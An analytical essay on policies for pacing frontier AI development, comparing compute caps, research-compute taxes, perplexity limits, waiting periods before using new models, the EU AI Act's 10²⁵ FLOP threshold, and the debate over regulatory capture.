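A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whether it comes from a power station in Poland or one in Peru. Felipe Calero, whose case against short pauses came up earlier, points out that this isn't true of compute. He writes that a FLOP a leading developer uses for research is not interchangeable with one a start-up uses. He also gives the example of AlphaFold, a specialised scientific model with large benefits and little risk.

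Training compute also doesn't add up the way emissions do. A thousand small factories warm the planet as much as one large factory with the same total emissions. But if 1,000 start-ups each train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, they use as much compute in total as one leading model, yet none of them has a model nearly as capable. A limit on the world's total training compute would treat the start-ups and the leading developer as equally dangerous.

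### How better methods break a fixed limit

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and every year better methods triple what developers get from each FLOP. The table shows the effective compute of a run just under the limit, and how far the government would have to lower the limit to keep effective compute constant.

| Years after the ban | Effective compute just under a fixed limit | Limit that keeps effective compute constant (FLOP) |
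|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 9 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

If better methods triple the effective compute of a fixed amount of actual compute each year, a developer who obeys a fixed legal limit can train a model with nine times the effective compute after two years. The government could lower the limit each year, but it would have to know how fast methods are improving, and estimates range from about 1.6-fold to tenfold a year. If it lowered the limit threefold a year and methods improved tenfold, developers could use about 11 times the intended effective compute after two years. A falling limit also brings more companies under the rules and creates a growing overhang of compute that developers have but may not use.

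The warming caused by each tonne of carbon dioxide is much less uncertain. The top of the likely range is 2.3 times the bottom, and the true figure hardly changes from year to year.

Limiting research compute might slow the improvement in methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute went into developing each. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A fixed cap would therefore rule out more of the compute-intensive ideas over time. But ideas that need less compute would remain, and Barnett's analysis suggests that compute caps alone probably wouldn't stop innovation.

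Even if AI methods stopped changing, nobody could calculate how much harm a given amount of compute would cause. AI researchers have no measured constant like the TCRE, and one may not exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it is a mistake to treat building AI as if it carried a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards, and the chance of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains and examines the model. Two companies could use the same amount of compute and create very different risks.

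### Measuring the result instead

One way to keep a limit effective as training methods improve is to restrict what a model can do rather than what goes into it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely options, and more capable models tend to score lower. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

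A better method lowers perplexity, so it counts towards the limit even without extra compute. But Pachocki himself acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare, don't correspond to particular dangers, and miss gains from later stages of training, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

Companies could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it is. They still think a perplexity limit would be worth having, though less useful than other proposals.

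None of these measures comes with an agreed limit. In the Paris Agreement, governments chose temperature limits, and scientists could then work out how many tonnes of carbon dioxide could be emitted. For AI, people disagree about which danger to limit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Such a limit is closer to a temperature limit than a FLOP count is, but there is no instrument for measuring how far AI surpasses human intelligence.

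### Calero's caps and taxes

Calero doesn't propose a total either. He wants governments to prepare limits they can tighten or relax, mostly on the compute companies use for research and development. Research on new methods accounts for most of that compute, so limiting it slows the improvements in methods that make a fixed cap on training ineffective.

His first measure is a hard annual cap on each company's research compute. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises as they approach it. The tax would start only above a certain amount, so small developers would pay nothing. A company could earn a higher cap with an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress safely.

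The third measure is a separate cap on any single training run. Without it, a company could put its whole research allowance into one model. If final training runs normally take a tenth of research compute, that model could be ten times the usual size.

Calero acknowledges several ways in which these limits could fail:

- A company could split itself into several companies, each with its own cap.
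- It could record research as work for customers. Auditors could check roughly by subtracting customers' use from the total compute the company owns, and a large training run would be harder to disguise.
- Researchers could still learn from other companies' methods, so progress across the field might slow less than progress inside each company.

His fourth measure, aimed at unemployment, is a tax on deployment, meaning the everyday running of models for users. The tax would rise with the model's capability because he assumes that more capable systems are more likely to replace workers than to help them. A flat tax would also penalise the systems that help. He would switch to a flat tax if the evidence showed that job losses followed the amount of AI use rather than its capability, and he would drop the tax if AI didn't replace workers.

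This is the most tentative of his proposals, because capability is hard to measure and companies can switch to open-weight models. Suppose a task costs $6 with a closed model and $10 with an open-weight model that does it equally well on a company's own chips. A tax of more than $4 on the closed model would drive customers to the open-weight model without slowing AI development.

### Why sudden harm favours a cap

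Calero considers caps suited to dangers that appear suddenly at some level, such as an AI takeover, and taxes suited to harm that grows smoothly, such as job losses.

Suppose a catastrophe becomes possible once companies use 100 units of research compute. Officials set a tax that they expect to hold use at 90 units, but the research is more profitable than they thought, so companies pay the tax and use 110. A cap of 90 units would have kept use below the threshold.

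Now suppose there is no such threshold, and each unit does $1 billion of harm by putting people out of work faster than they can find new jobs. If each unit is taxed at $1 billion, companies will use the extra 20 units only if they expect to gain more than $20 billion, the amount of harm those units do. A cap of 90 would have blocked research worth more than the harm it caused. Newell and Pizer favoured a carbon price for a similar reason.

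A tax also lets officials predict what a rule will cost the industry, while a cap set too low could do far more economic damage than they intended. Because companies become willing to pay more as AI improves, a tax allows some growth and reduces the overhang, but it also restrains growth less over time unless officials keep raising the rate. Calero mentions another exception in a footnote, which is that a tax leaves compute with whoever will pay most for it, and those may be the developers doing the most dangerous research.

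He doubts permit trading, which many governments use for carbon dioxide, for the same reason. When one power station sells another a permit for a tonne, warming stays the same, but if a start-up that makes translation software sells its compute permits to a leading developer, the danger may rise even though total compute doesn't.

### What the existing rules and proposals limit

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The threshold counts only the compute behind a single model, although the Act calls that compute "cumulative". A company that fulfils these duties can train as many such models as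 it likes, so the threshold does not limit total compute.

A rough unit is good enough for deciding which models a law should cover. LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, calls compute thresholds an excellent first filter and recommends adding tests of what the models can do. If a threshold covers a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork, whereas an error in a cap could stop useful work or permit something dangerous.

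A fixed compute threshold goes out of date even when it is used only as a filter. Models far from the frontier exceed it as training runs grow, and models that stay below it become more dangerous as methods improve.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft that Andrea Miotti helped write, would go further by banning AI systems above a set size worldwide. Even this treaty would limit each system separately and set no total for developers to use up.

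In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter does not set a limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability.

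By November, people still disagreed about what such a policy would restrict. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits it might not bring.

Larsen and Dean offer one of the more specific versions of such a budget. From January 2027, each company could use at most 15% of its compute to make AI more capable, and would shift the rest to customers, safety research and other uses. In their example, a company without a limit uses 66%. They roughly estimate that the limit would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year.

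Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If the company's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, then 15% of next year's total equals 60% of this year's. The company would regain its present research compute after about 13 months. A limit on the share therefore sets research back once, and research compute then grows as fast as before.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November proposal limits how soon a developer can use a new model for research. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones, and especially about a future version in which they do so without people. In the passage that *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes, he suggests requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next ones. A government agency could extend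 the wait substantially.

Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait of its own. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these waits would gain, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The first two columns of delays are Lifland's estimates, and the last is Gould and Bostock's.

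| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 in the first two columns) | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep using their previous best model, which is only slightly behind. The 126 days is about a third of a year, while Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. These results depend on one model of a process that has never happened, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. He also assumed the wait would apply to every small improvement. If it applied only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

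Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continued. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose much of its lead through the postponement while the date when someone builds a dangerous system barely changes.

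*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining a cap on research compute, which slows progress immediately, with a waiting period, which has more effect later.

| Rule or proposal | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing directly | Extra duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2023 draft treaty | Size of each AI system | A ban |
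| Calero | Each company's research compute per year, and the size of each training run | A rising tax, then a ban |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of compute spent on making AI more capable | The company moves compute to other uses |
| Pachocki | Perplexity and other measurements | Developers wait for a safety milestone |
| Amodei | Use of a new model to build the next | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |

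### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they cover. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's plan within hours. He called audits and similar duties "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and said the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If testing and audits cost $5 million a year, for example, they would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

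Sacks had already criticised Anthropic's draft bill, which reached the press in October and classified models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. He said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes reports that he also said the threshold is about 100 times below the compute of leading models. The worry predates this dispute. Sastry and Heim (2024) and their co-authors, who themselves support using compute to govern AI, warned that badly designed rules could centralise power.

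Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this reply addressed particular complaints but missed the bill's central problem. Amodei (2026) had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic supports regulation even when this gets it accused of regulatory capture. That statement describes the accusation but doesn't answer the argument about fixed costs.

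A better answer, which VandeHei and Allen mention, is that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Exempting every small developer would leave that risk unaddressed. But the risk is a reason to regulate particular dangerous abilities, which a FLOP count predicts poorly.

Sacks's argument is strong against duties that cost every developer about the same, but much weaker against a cap on research compute or a waiting period for the most capable models, because these mainly restrict the leaders. Calero lists the opposite drawback, that caps on each company would hold back only the leaders and let more followers catch up. For the duties, LawAI recommends exemptions and tiered requirements. A start-up just over 10²⁵ FLOP might only have to test for a few dangerous abilities, while a company at 10²⁷ would also have to pay for outside audits and permanent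 evaluators.
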